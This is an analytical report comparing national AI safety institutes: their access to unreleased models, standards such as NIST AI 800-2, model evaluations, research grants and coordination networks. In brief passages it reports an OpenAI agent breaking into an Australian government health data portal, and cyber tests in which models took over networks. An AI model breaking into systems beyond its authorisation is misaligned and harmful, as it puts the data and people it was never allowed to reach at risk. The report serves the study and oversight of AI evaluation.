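A possible explanation for Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after a US review. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed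 the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The evidence that the request was made is fairly good, although both officials were anonymous and neither company confirmed it. It is less clear that the request was the reason for Anthropic's decision.

Officially, the White House had asked only for a delay, and the request wasn't binding. But a delay of a few weeks can rule out testing before release. The companies also had reason to take the request seriously, because earlier that year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

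The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two press reports. The gap in access was longer for Mythos 5.1, and none of the October accounts mentions the institute receiving it.

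Narayan announced the next day that the institute was testing the latest models. This is weak evidence that the dispute was over, because the only model he named, Gemini 4 Argon, belongs to Google, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Zero Energy results in December are much better evidence, at least for OpenAI. Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, saying that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

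### Does an institute that loses access lose capacity?

An institute that loses access to a model loses part of its ability to test. In September 2026 the institute could not have said anything first-hand about Mythos 5.1, however good its staff were. But it still had its staff, cyber ranges and Inspect, so it could presumably have started testing soon after a model arrived. An institute with full access but nobody able to build a cyber range would be in a much worse position, because hiring and training a team takes far longer than reversing a decision in Washington.

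How much the institute loses depends on what it can test instead. It can buy access to public models after release, but it would usually have to test them with their safeguards on, and some models, such as Mythos Preview, are never sold to the general public. It can also run open-weight models, which anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier, so an institute that could test only open models would see new cyber capabilities roughly that much later. That was a long delay in 2026, when the best model in April took over an undefended network in 3 of 10 attempts and, by December, two models had solved a hardened network in every completed run.

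A long loss of access would probably also reduce the institute's capacity in other ways. Some researchers would leave if they could no longer work on the newest models, and the institute would find it harder to tell whether its tests were still difficult enough. Seventeen days is too short for either effect to matter much.

A legal right to access would fix only part of this problem. In a September 2026 letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance*, the House of Commons science committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. A British law could require companies to submit models they want to sell in Britain. But it would have done little to secure access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering there, and it couldn't override an American export ban.

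Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making the institute less dependent on early access to models. They would like it to turn Inspect into an industry standard and help set the requirements for private firms that test AI systems used in critical infrastructure. This seems a sensible precaution, although they acknowledge that the government would have to widen the institute's remit. It would also make the institute more like a standards and measurement body, and standards work can't replace knowing what an unreleased model can do.

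### Australia's smaller version

Britain has few frontier AI developers of its own, since Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned, and Australia has none. Australia's AI Safety Institute opened in 2026 inside the industry department, with a small fraction of the British institute's budget. It is neither a regulator nor a statutory body, according to its job advertisement for a general manager. It lists three goals: testing new models and applications, helping regulators and agencies respond to AI risks, and shaping international governance in Australia's interests. Only the first is an evaluator's work. But in a mid-2026 speech, *AI Safety Forum*, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, described the institute as "a national testing capability" rather than a think tank, so it is probably best to treat it as an in-house evaluator for now.

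Australia's AI Safety Institute has also been recruiting people to test models. Its advertisement for a *Head of AI Safety Research and Testing* asked for experience of designing safety evaluations for frontier models. The team already includes people who have worked at the UK institute and Google DeepMind. According to a post on the personal blog hey.paris, the first advertisements covered misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, cyberattacks, loss of control and influence operations. This list is close to the British one.

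It isn't obvious that a small institute should repeat British tests. The blog post argues that testing a model after its worldwide release does more to document risks than to prevent them. It also raises the question of how well the systems used by Australian agencies handle Indigenous names, regional accents and local rules. No foreign institute is likely to answer that. But a government that has never run a frontier evaluation will struggle to judge those it receives from abroad, so repeating a few of them may be worthwhile.

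There is little public evidence of what the institute has tested. Charlton said it was testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month, but he named no model and gave no results. The partners may be doing much of the work. They include the Australian Signals Directorate, which is the country's signals intelligence and cyber agency, and CSIRO, its national science agency. Before the institute existed, Australia relied on outside researchers for an international exercise on testing models in different languages. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) credits people from CSIRO, the non-profit Gradient Institute, two private firms and a university.

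The two projects that Charlton described in detail are closer to research than to testing models before release. The Australian institute is working with the Gradient Institute on a framework for risks that arise when many AI agents interact, such as malicious instructions spreading from one agent to the next. CSIRO leads the other project, which involves British partners and studies how humans can oversee capable AI systems at scale. Charlton expected results by the end of 2026.

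On 25 May 2026 Australia and the UK signed a memorandum of understanding between their institutes. They agreed to share information on what frontier models can do, develop good evaluation practice together and exchange research findings, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The memorandum also allows staff exchanges, which may be the most valuable part for a new institute, since much of the skill in testing models is hard to write down. Australia signed a similar agreement with Canada the same month.

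The British government's announcement doesn't mention sharing access to models, and the UK institute probably couldn't offer it, because its access to unreleased models is on terms agreed with each developer. Australia therefore needs its own agreements. Its institute says it has memorandums of understanding with frontier developers, but doesn't say which developers or whether the memorandums cover testing before release.

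Australia may eventually have a firmer right to test models than Britain does. In September 2026 its government disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. On 10 November it announced that it would legislate to make frontier companies operating in Australia allow independent evaluations of their models. A new regulator would enforce the rules, and the institute would provide technical expertise. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that there was no draft bill, start date or threshold for which models would be covered. The institute might not carry out the evaluations itself. If the law let companies choose a private tester, the institute could end up reading that tester's results instead of running its own tests.

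## How does an institute built around standards and measurement work?

A standards and measurement body works mostly through tests that other people run. It decides what evaluators should measure, drafts a method, takes public comments and publishes guidance. It usually has no power to make companies, government agencies and standards organisations adopt the guidance, so it depends on them to choose to. The main example is the US centre, which is part of NIST. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but many of its documents still use an older abbreviation, CAISI.

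### One guideline from draft to adoption

On 30 January 2026 the US centre published a draft guideline, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, in which a model works through a fixed set of tasks and software scores the results. These tests are common, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for making them valid, transparent and reproducible are "only beginning to emerge".

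The centre first chose to limit the guideline to automated benchmarks and leave other kinds of evaluation to later documents. Automated benchmarks can't answer every question about a model, but they are useful to organisations with little time, money or expertise. In November 2026 the centre requested comments on one of these later documents, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system's help than without it.

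To write AI 800-2, the centre drew on its own tests of frontier models and on research at NIST and elsewhere. The draft has three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Reporting matters because it affects whether readers can compare results. Suppose one developer reports 80% on a coding benchmark and another reports 75%. The comparison means little if the first model had ten attempts at each task and the second had one, and readers can't know that unless both developers disclose the number of attempts.

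The public then had 60 days to comment. The centre asked, among other things, which practices were already established and which were still emerging. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study AI agents asked for the guideline to cover evaluating reliability. A model can have a good average score and still fail unpredictably from one run to the next.

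Eighteen civil society groups sent a joint response, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). According to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed it, they wanted civil rights principles to be explicit requirements, and benchmarks for particular areas such as housing and lending. The first request will probably fail, because the White House has told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its main AI risk framework, and a voluntary guideline can't require much anyway. The centre didn't plan to publish the comments, so outsiders will find it hard to tell which of them changed the text.

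The final version doesn't seem to have appeared by late November 2026. An earlier guideline, AI 800-1, on preventing people from misusing powerful models, has taken even longer. The centre published a first draft in July 2024, and NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) gives March 2025 as the deadline for comments on the second. A year after that deadline, a NIST overview of the centre's guidelines didn't mention AI 800-1. The change of administration may explain part of the delay. Benchmarks can go out of date faster than this, although advice on how to report a result should last longer than any particular benchmark.

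An early sign of adoption came two weeks after the draft of AI 800-2 was released, when the International Network published its consensus on automated evaluations. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents the consensus as reflecting the centre's work, including the draft. This is weak evidence, partly because NIST is describing its own influence. The consensus also came from the San Diego meeting in December 2025, before the draft was public. The centre hosted that meeting, so it may have influenced the other members, but they may also have influenced the draft.

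NIST has a separate route to formal standards, which it calls "zero drafts". It writes an early version of a standard with public input, then submits it to the private-sector-led bodies that develop standards. NIST expects its zero draft on AI testing to fit with the international standards published by ISO and IEC. It took comments on an outline until September 2025, but as of March 2026 it had not yet released the full text. If it does, the standards bodies will still have to do their own drafting and voting, so a finished standard is probably years away.

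### The US centre's place in NIST

Being housed at NIST gives the centre access to measurement specialists but makes its work hard to separate from its host's. A March 2026 overview places the centre beside NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which also evaluates AI systems and works on international standards (NIST, 2026). The two cooperate closely, and NIST's *New Report* describes their joint publication, AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmark results. Statistics matter because a score of 70 out of 100 could describe how a model did on those particular questions or estimate how it would do on similar ones, and the estimate is much more uncertain.

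They also share the AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, which promotes industry-led standards for AI agents and research on agent security (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*).

NIST also gets outside expertise on methods from a consortium of organisations, which it announced in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and which brought together more than 280 members. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and divided its work among six task groups. One works on the zero draft on AI testing, another on templates for documenting models and datasets, and a third on chemical and biological security. Members sign a research agreement with NIST. Likely users of a method can help write it, which may make them more willing to adopt it. Joining takes little effort, so membership is weak evidence that an organisation has changed how it tests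 models.

The centre also has voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and the centre later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

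Developers often give the centre versions of their models with safeguards weakened or removed. Some agreements waive the usual terms of service so that testers can try to break the safeguards that remain. The centre chairs a taskforce on dangerous subjects called TRAINS, whose members include the Department of Energy, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Staff from member agencies can take part in the tests, and the May agreements allow testing in classified settings.

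### How the centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

The centre doesn't need an agreement to test open-weight models. In April 2026 it evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the gap at about eight months.

The centre ran the model on nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't choose the ones that made V4 Pro look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on a set of difficult science questions, to check that it was running the model properly.

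To combine the results, the centre borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance on easier ones. The centre estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks and converted them to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving. The headline figure comes from the closeness of V4 Pro's score to that of GPT-5, which was eight months old.

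The single ability score combines results that differ widely between domains. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but scored 46% against Opus's 63% on abstract reasoning puzzles and 44% against 60% on PortBench, a programming test that the centre built and kept private. The eight-month gap depends on weighting all five domains equally, and would be much smaller for someone who cared mainly about mathematics.

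V4 Pro did relatively badly on the tests that were least likely to be in its training data. Its public scores may be inflated, or it may just be worse at those kinds of tasks. Outsiders can't check the PortBench result, which is awkward for a body that promotes reproducible evaluation. But publishing the tasks would let developers train on them, so some secrecy is probably justified.

The UK institute had put V4 Pro and another open model four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tests. This is compatible with the American figure because the two institutes used different tests and the British estimate covered only one domain. But a minister who saw both numbers could easily think they measured the same thing, and preventing such confusion is a major purpose of measurement standards.

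### Is the US centre a standards body or a hybrid?

The centre's current task list suggests that testing is at least as important as standards. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks. Four mainly involve evaluation: testing for national security risks, comparing American and foreign systems, looking for vulnerabilities and foreign influence, and coordinating tests with other agencies. The other two are developing guidelines and voluntary standards, and representing American interests abroad, including in international standards.

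The centre is supposed to "lead" evaluations but work with other NIST staff on standards.

There is still a good argument for calling the institute a standards body. It produced several documents on evaluation methods in 2026, and AI 800-2 drew directly on its experience of testing models. On this view, it tests models partly to learn how to write better methods. That is plausible for PortBench or the work on statistics, but less so for its series of assessments of Chinese models, which are mainly intended to inform the government how far behind those models are.

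"Hybrid" is therefore the most accurate label, though a published breakdown of staff by task would be much better evidence than a list of duties. When comparing countries, it makes sense to count the centre's standards work with the rest of NIST's standards work, and to count its testing separately.

### Japan's institute

Japan's institute has done much less testing. Most of its output has been guidance, in keeping with its early plan to leave research and development to others. Its main document, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (J-AISI, 2024), is a guide to what developers and providers should consider when they evaluate an AI system. The institute extended it to systems that handle images and other media in March 2025, and to AI agents in July 2026. A summary by J-AISI lists the guide's sources, which include Japan's own business guidelines, two NIST documents and a Singaporean catalogue of evaluations.

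The institute has also published guides to red-teaming, data quality, responding to AI incidents and appointing a chief AI officer. In September 2025 it released an open-source tool that turns the first two guides into tests, because companies had found that step difficult. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements, according to J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The institute's staff have also served as secretaries for Japanese committees that deal with international AI standards, and chaired the committees that drafted two national standards.

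Much of the technical work behind this output is done by other organisations. In *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (April 2026), a draft plan for strengthening Japan's institute, the Cabinet Office judged that the institute lacked the staff and money to build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself. It had relied on the results of partner laboratories and had recently started to pay private firms. For example, the National Institute of Informatics built datasets for making Japanese-language models safer, and the institute shared them abroad under its own name. NEC and other contractors built a tool that checks models for harmful output, which the institute also released as its own. The Cabinet Office concluded that the institute had ended up producing only guides for companies.

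That conclusion is slightly harsh, since it leaves out the work on formal standards, but it fits what is known about the institute's other projects. Slides from AIST (2025), one of the partner laboratories, describe a national project in which unpaid volunteers build safety benchmarks and the institute handles the administration.

The institute's structure also resembles a coordinator's. It links 12 ministries and agencies with five research and technology organisations, and had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026. It describes itself as a "virtual organization" and says its many layers of governance make it slow. But its own staff also write and revise guides and sit on standards committees, so it is probably best described as a standards body that depends on coordination for most of its technical content.

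This may change soon, because the government set aside ¥8.8 billion in a supplementary budget to strengthen the institute, including its ability to build tools and test models. Under the draft plan, the institute would build an evaluation environment by March 2027, run evaluations within about three years, and grow to 60 staff and then 100. It had six teams in March 2026, including one for standards, but slides that J-AISI (2026) published in July show three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. The standards staff may have moved to another team. Still, Japan seems to be heading for the same mixture of testing and guidance as the United States, perhaps because it is hard to write good methods without using them.

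### How could adoption be measured?

The value of a method depends on how many people use it and how much it improves their work. If a tenth of the NIST consortium's 280 or so members each ran one better evaluation a month because of AI 800-2, that would be more than 300 a year, compared with the 40 or so evaluations that the US centre had completed in total by May 2026. But the centre's list of outputs would show only one document. Nobody knows whether anything like this is happening, since companies don't have to tell NIST when they adopt its advice.

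An institute's methods are easiest to trace through later documents. The Japanese guide, for example, names the NIST documents it used. One is the risk framework that the White House wants NIST to revise, so an American method can stay in use abroad after the US government has changed it. However, a citation doesn't prove that anyone tests models differently.

Software provides better evidence of an institute's influence. The US centre ran its agent tests of V4 Pro with Inspect, the UK institute's framework, so the British tool clearly affected how another government tested a model. Downloads of Japan's tool would be weaker evidence, because many people download software and never use it.

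Researchers could also sample published evaluation reports from before and after AI 800-2 and check how many follow particular practices, such as disclosing the computing budget or the uncertainty of a score. They would need to exclude practices that were already common before the guideline, to avoid crediting it with them. This approach would miss private evaluations, which may be the majority.

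Government contracts would be easier to count. The centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI that the government buys. If government contracts started to require AI 800-2, which is a voluntary guideline, companies would have to follow it to win those contracts.

All of these measure whether people use a method, and people can use a bad one. A better test would be to give several institutes the same model and see whether their results become more similar once they share a method. Currently, the US centre's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a common programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and token budgets. The International Network could include this kind of comparison in its joint tests. It would be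 expensive and would work only for models that several institutes can access, but it would show whether the method had improved measurement.

Any of these measures would need several years of data. AI 800-2 was still a draft for most or all of 2026, so low adoption that year would be very weak evidence that the centre's standards work had failed.

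## How does an institute that mainly funds or hosts research work?

In a research-funding programme, a ministry usually gives money to a funding body, which invites proposals, selects some and pays researchers who stay at their universities or laboratories. The researchers publish their findings, which officials may or may not use.

The Canadian institute is the main example. The federal innovation department, ISED, launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. An office at ISED handles policy and international work while two other organisations handle the research, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. CIFAR, a research charity, funds researchers who propose their own projects. The National Research Council (NRC), the government's largest research organisation, runs government-directed projects. CIFAR got C$27 million, according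 to its *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). That is more than half of the original budget and the best reason to call the institute a research-funding programme.

### From public money to a finding

The government chooses topics only loosely. The institute's priorities for 2025–26 were assessing the risks of AI systems, studying how they work and interact with the real world, and making them safer. Nearly any AI safety project would fit these priorities, so CIFAR and the programme's co-directors, Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, probably made the real choices. They planned to start with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten human survival, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025).

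CIFAR then funds projects through several schemes, including Catalyst Grants for short, risky projects and Solution Networks for longer collaborations. The first ten Catalyst projects, announced in June 2025, each got C$100,000 for one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Two Solution Networks followed in November, one on AI-generated material in the justice system and the other on models' bias against dialects. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports a 2025 total of C$2.4 million, 12 projects and more than 55 experts. If the C$2.4 million covers only the ten Catalyst projects and two networks, the networks got about C$700,000 each on average.

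CIFAR added four projects in February 2026, with C$165,000 each for the first year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). In March it added eight more Catalyst projects, which share just over C$1 million (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). These additions brought the total to 24 projects and a little over C$4 million, so most of the C$27 million was still to come. The 2026 announcements list the winners but not the number of applicants or the selection criteria, so it is hard to tell how competitive the grants are.

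Researchers chose the questions for the March projects. One team is designing a way for Indigenous communities to govern AI, drawing partly on the Haudenosaunee Great Law of Peace. Another is testing whether repeated conversations with a chatbot change voters' views more than a single conversation does. Officials might have thought of the second project, but probably not the first. The drawback of letting researchers choose is that they may not propose the project the government most needs.

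The route is also slow. The government budgeted the money in April 2024, and CIFAR announced the first grants 14 months later. Those grants ran for a year, so the first projects were due to finish around mid-2026, more than two years after the budget. That is too late to help decide how to respond to a particular model such as Mythos Preview, though it is fine for questions that will still matter in five years.

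The researchers publish under their own names and those of their universities, so the institute's list of publications understates how much research it has funded. The work that CIFAR credits to the programme's first year includes a study by the Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre, of how reliable and accurate 11 leading models are. The safety institute itself has published much less. By late 2025 it had published a research agenda on AI-generated content, written with Australia for the International Network, and had contributed to joint test results and an inventory of risk assessment tools. Its first blog post, on what information evaluators should share, came out on 8 July 2026, 20 months after the launch, according to ISED's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

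There is little public evidence about the last step, use by government. The courts are obvious users for the network on AI-generated evidence, and the institute says it wants to give the rest of government guidance and tools. But there is no public example of a Canadian ministry changing a decision because of a CIFAR project. It may be too early for one, because the first grants ended only recently.

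### Canada's in-house laboratory

The NRC is a faster route because its scientists already work for the state. The government gave it projects on priorities such as cybersecurity and projects involving other countries' institutes, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). By late 2025 it had started 13 projects, on subjects including deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of AI agents, and benchmarks. CIFAR had funded 12 by then, although these counts don't show how much work each project involves.

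In 2026 the National Research Council of Canada began hiring for an AI Safety Lab, which the institute funds. *AI Safety Lab Lead (RCO)*, a job advertisement that closed in June, was for someone to build a team and run large-scale evaluations of frontier models. It listed Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as examples of relevant tools. The salary range was C$119,688 to C$168,192, well below the £145,000 that the UK institute can pay, and applicants had to be bilingual. The job required a basic background check covering five years, which suggests that the lab would not start with highly classified work.

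When Canada's institute launched, The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported that the institute's mandate included testing models but that officials hadn't decided whether to seek access to them before release. The OECD's policy database lists technical evaluation first among the institute's core activities. That listing describes the mandate better than what the institute has done, since Canada's part in the joint tests was mostly language work.

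The government promised another C$50 million in June 2026, in ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models, but it didn't divide the money among these tasks. If most of it goes to the new lab, the institute will become a hybrid of funder and evaluator. For now, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) still pairs Canadian research with British expertise in testing. The two governments also plan to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

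### Singapore and South Korea

Singapore and South Korea also placed their institutes in research organisations, but the researchers there have a much more direct part in testing.

| Institute | Funds others? | Does research itself? | Tests models? | Where the experts work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes, through CIFAR | Yes, through the NRC | Building a lab to do so | Universities, research institutes and the NRC |
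| Singapore | Yes, but not its only role | Yes | Yes | A public university and partner bodies |
| South Korea | Not as a main activity | Yes | Yes | A public research institute |

Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University, has done its own research and supported projects at other institutions. Its strong record in the International Network's joint tests is good evidence that a government can get timely work from a university if it gives a specific centre ongoing responsibility for that work. A professor with a one-year grant to study something else would have had no reason to interrupt that research to test models.

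Singapore's arrangement depends on partners, including the AI Verify Foundation, which makes the Moonshot software. If the university's researchers left, Singapore would keep the software but might struggle to design new tests.

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside ETRI, a large state-funded laboratory for electronics and telecommunications. Although its host is a research organisation, the institute fits the research-funding type poorly because it has its own policy, evaluation and research staff and has run models in a joint test. These staff are employees of a public laboratory with a mandate to test, so the government doesn't have to wait for a call for proposals.

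A possible drawback of hosting an institute at ETRI is that ETRI also develops AI technology. The institute's evaluators may have good access to engineers, but they may also find it awkward to criticise their host's work. This conflict is probably mild when they test American or Chinese frontier models, and more serious when they test Korean systems that ETRI helped to build.

### The UK institute's grants

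Evaluators also fund outside research. The UK institute leads the Alignment Project, an international coalition that pays for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The institute also has a systemic safety grant programme, for research on protecting the hospitals, banks and other parts of society that use AI, and a Challenge Fund for work on safeguards and control. Both offered up to £200,000 per project.

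Canada's four February projects belong to the Alignment Project, which gives researchers computing resources and expert support as well as money. This involves a closer relationship than an ordinary grant does, and may help the UK institute learn of useful results early. Both countries can also list the same four projects among their achievements.

One of them shows how outside research can improve an evaluator's tests. Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, is studying how to estimate the chance of very rare failures. Suppose that testers send a model 10,000 independent prompts and it never gives a dangerous answer. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that clean result is

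(1 − *p*)^10,000

This is about 5% when *p* is 3 in 10,000, so the test can rule out failure rates much above that but can't distinguish 3 in 10,000 from one in a million. If the model has a million conversations a day, the first rate would mean 300 dangerous answers a day and the second would mean one. Better statistics could narrow this range without millions of prompts.

An institute busy testing the next model would struggle to spare someone to work on this problem for a year or two, so it makes sense to pay a university statistician to do it. The UK institute can also use the results more easily than an organisation that only funds research, because it has staff who run tests every week and know which problems hinder their work.

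### Do outside researchers count as state capacity?

The argument against counting these researchers is that the state can't tell them what to do. A grant holder works for a university, chose the research question and has teaching and other projects. The grant doesn't come with security clearance or access to unreleased models. When it ends, the postdoctoral researchers may move to another country or to an AI company. A government that has funded 24 projects could therefore still have no researchers it can assign to work on a dangerous model when one appears.

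In late 2026, Canada's government disclosed an apparent AI-enabled attack on its systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents. Days later, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced C$2 million for the country's AI safety institute to research cyber defences, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Research funded by the new grants might help detect later attacks, but it couldn't help much with this one. Solomon didn't directly answer when reporters asked whether the government's own cyber defenders needed more money.

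One argument for funding outside researchers is that it gives a small country access to experts it could never employ directly. CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, which would pay the salaries of 14 to 20 people at the rate advertised for the NRC's lab lead, before pensions or equipment. The awards supported more than 55 experts, though most of them probably spend only part of their time on the projects. The government also gets a wider range of expertise, including sociologists, economists and lawyers whom a testing team might never hire. Some of the best computer scientists would also refuse a government job at any salary the NRC could offer.

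The grants can also enlarge the reserve of researchers. The first ten Catalyst projects could support up to 20 postdoctoral researchers, some of whom may later want to work at the NRC's lab. For a country worried about losing its AI researchers to American companies, a larger reserve may be worth more than the papers the grants produce.

Grant holders are not a reserve in the army's sense, because reservists train for the job and have to report when called, while grant holders have never agreed to be called up. Many would want to help in an emergency and might well do so, but it is hard to plan around good will. The government also needs someone who knows which researcher to call and can understand the answer. Staff at the NRC's lab could do this, which is a good reason to build it even if it stays much smaller than the British testing team.

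It seems best to count outside researchers towards an institute's capacity for slow work, such as developing new methods, but not towards its capacity to respond quickly unless they have a standing agreement to help. The agreement could cover how soon they would start, what they could access and who would pay. An institute could report how many people have signed such an agreement, and test it by asking the signatories to assess a newly released model within two weeks.

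Without a rule like this, any public money for AI safety could make an institute look stronger. In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to develop safer AI (CityNews, 2026, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*). Canada's share is C$150 million (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*), three times the Canadian institute's original budget. That money could easily do more for AI safety than the institute's own grants, but it doesn't give the institute any more staff to test models.

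## How does an institute that coordinates other bodies work?

A coordination network gets nearly all its technical work from organisations that existed before it. A few officials decide what the government needs to know about AI, split the work into projects and ask agencies and laboratories to take them on. The partners use their own staff and usually their own money. The officials then pool the results and present them to ministers and foreign institutes as the work of a national institute.

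The main example is France's National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA). Its mission is to bring together the main national bodies already working in the field, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025).

### Who runs INESIA?

Two parts of the French government steer INESIA. One is the economy ministry's directorate for business, the DGE. The other is the SGDSN, the general secretariat for defence and national security, which reports to the prime minister. The institute has four members:

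- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national computing research institute
- LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory
- PEReN, a government team that helps regulators examine digital platforms

The government launched INESIA on 31 January 2025, a few days before the AI Action Summit in Paris. In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), the head of its AI programme explains that the institute has no legal personality and that the launch created no new entity. Inria had already worked on AI evaluation with the other three members for over a year and, according to CFG, had run an AI Evaluation Center with LNE since July 2024. The launch therefore mostly gave an existing collaboration a name, two supervisors and a common strategy.

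INESIA is unusual because its experts work for other organisations, which keep their own managers and priorities. Its lack of legal personality matters less. The UK institute is a directorate of a ministry, so it presumably isn't a separate legal entity either, yet it has a large budget and its own testers.

It is less clear whether INESIA has its own budget. A ministry could set money aside for it without making it a legal entity. The clearest example of new money went to a partner, Inria. In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, under the national investment plan France 2030, according to LaLIST's *Billet : Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). This is probably the programme Inria described in 2025 as one of INESIA's missions. But Inria runs it, so the DGE and SGDSN probably can't move the money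 to ANSSI if cyberattacks become more urgent.

*Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, a paper by the think tank Institut Montaigne, proposed a different model for France: an AI authority that would mainly evaluate the most advanced systems and help companies manage their risks. The evaluation centre was supposed to be the first step towards it. France created the centre, but then built a network around it instead of the authority.

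### What has INESIA delivered?

INESIA's early work is hard to separate from that of its members. Inria credits the institute with contributing to a report on the cybersecurity risks of AI, probably the one that ANSSI presented on 7 February 2025. INESIA had launched a week earlier, so its members must have done most of the work before it existed. ANSSI lists 19 international partners and five French institutions as co-signatories, including Inria, LNE and PEReN, but not INESIA.

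Inria also announced a public ranking of language models on tests in French, one of which would use questions from the baccalauréat, the school-leaving exam. Its partners on the project included LNE, the public supercomputing body GENCI and the company Hugging Face. France's part in the July 2025 joint exercise on AI agents is still the best evidence that the arrangement can produce the kind of work other institutes do.

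INESIA got its first detailed plan about a year after its launch. The roadmap for 2026 and 2027 has 11 projects, which LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* (2026) describes under four headings:

| Part of the roadmap | Examples of projects |
|---|---|
| Support for regulation | Evaluation tools for the 16 or more French regulators that will enforce the EU's AI Act; an open-source library for testing detectors of AI-generated content; methods for testing the security of AI products |
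| Systemic risks | Assessing those risks independently of developers; evaluating AI agents; strengthening France's place among the institutes |
| Performance and reliability | Open challenges on particular evaluation tasks |
| Shared work | Following new research; annual scientific meetings; software and hardware for running evaluations |

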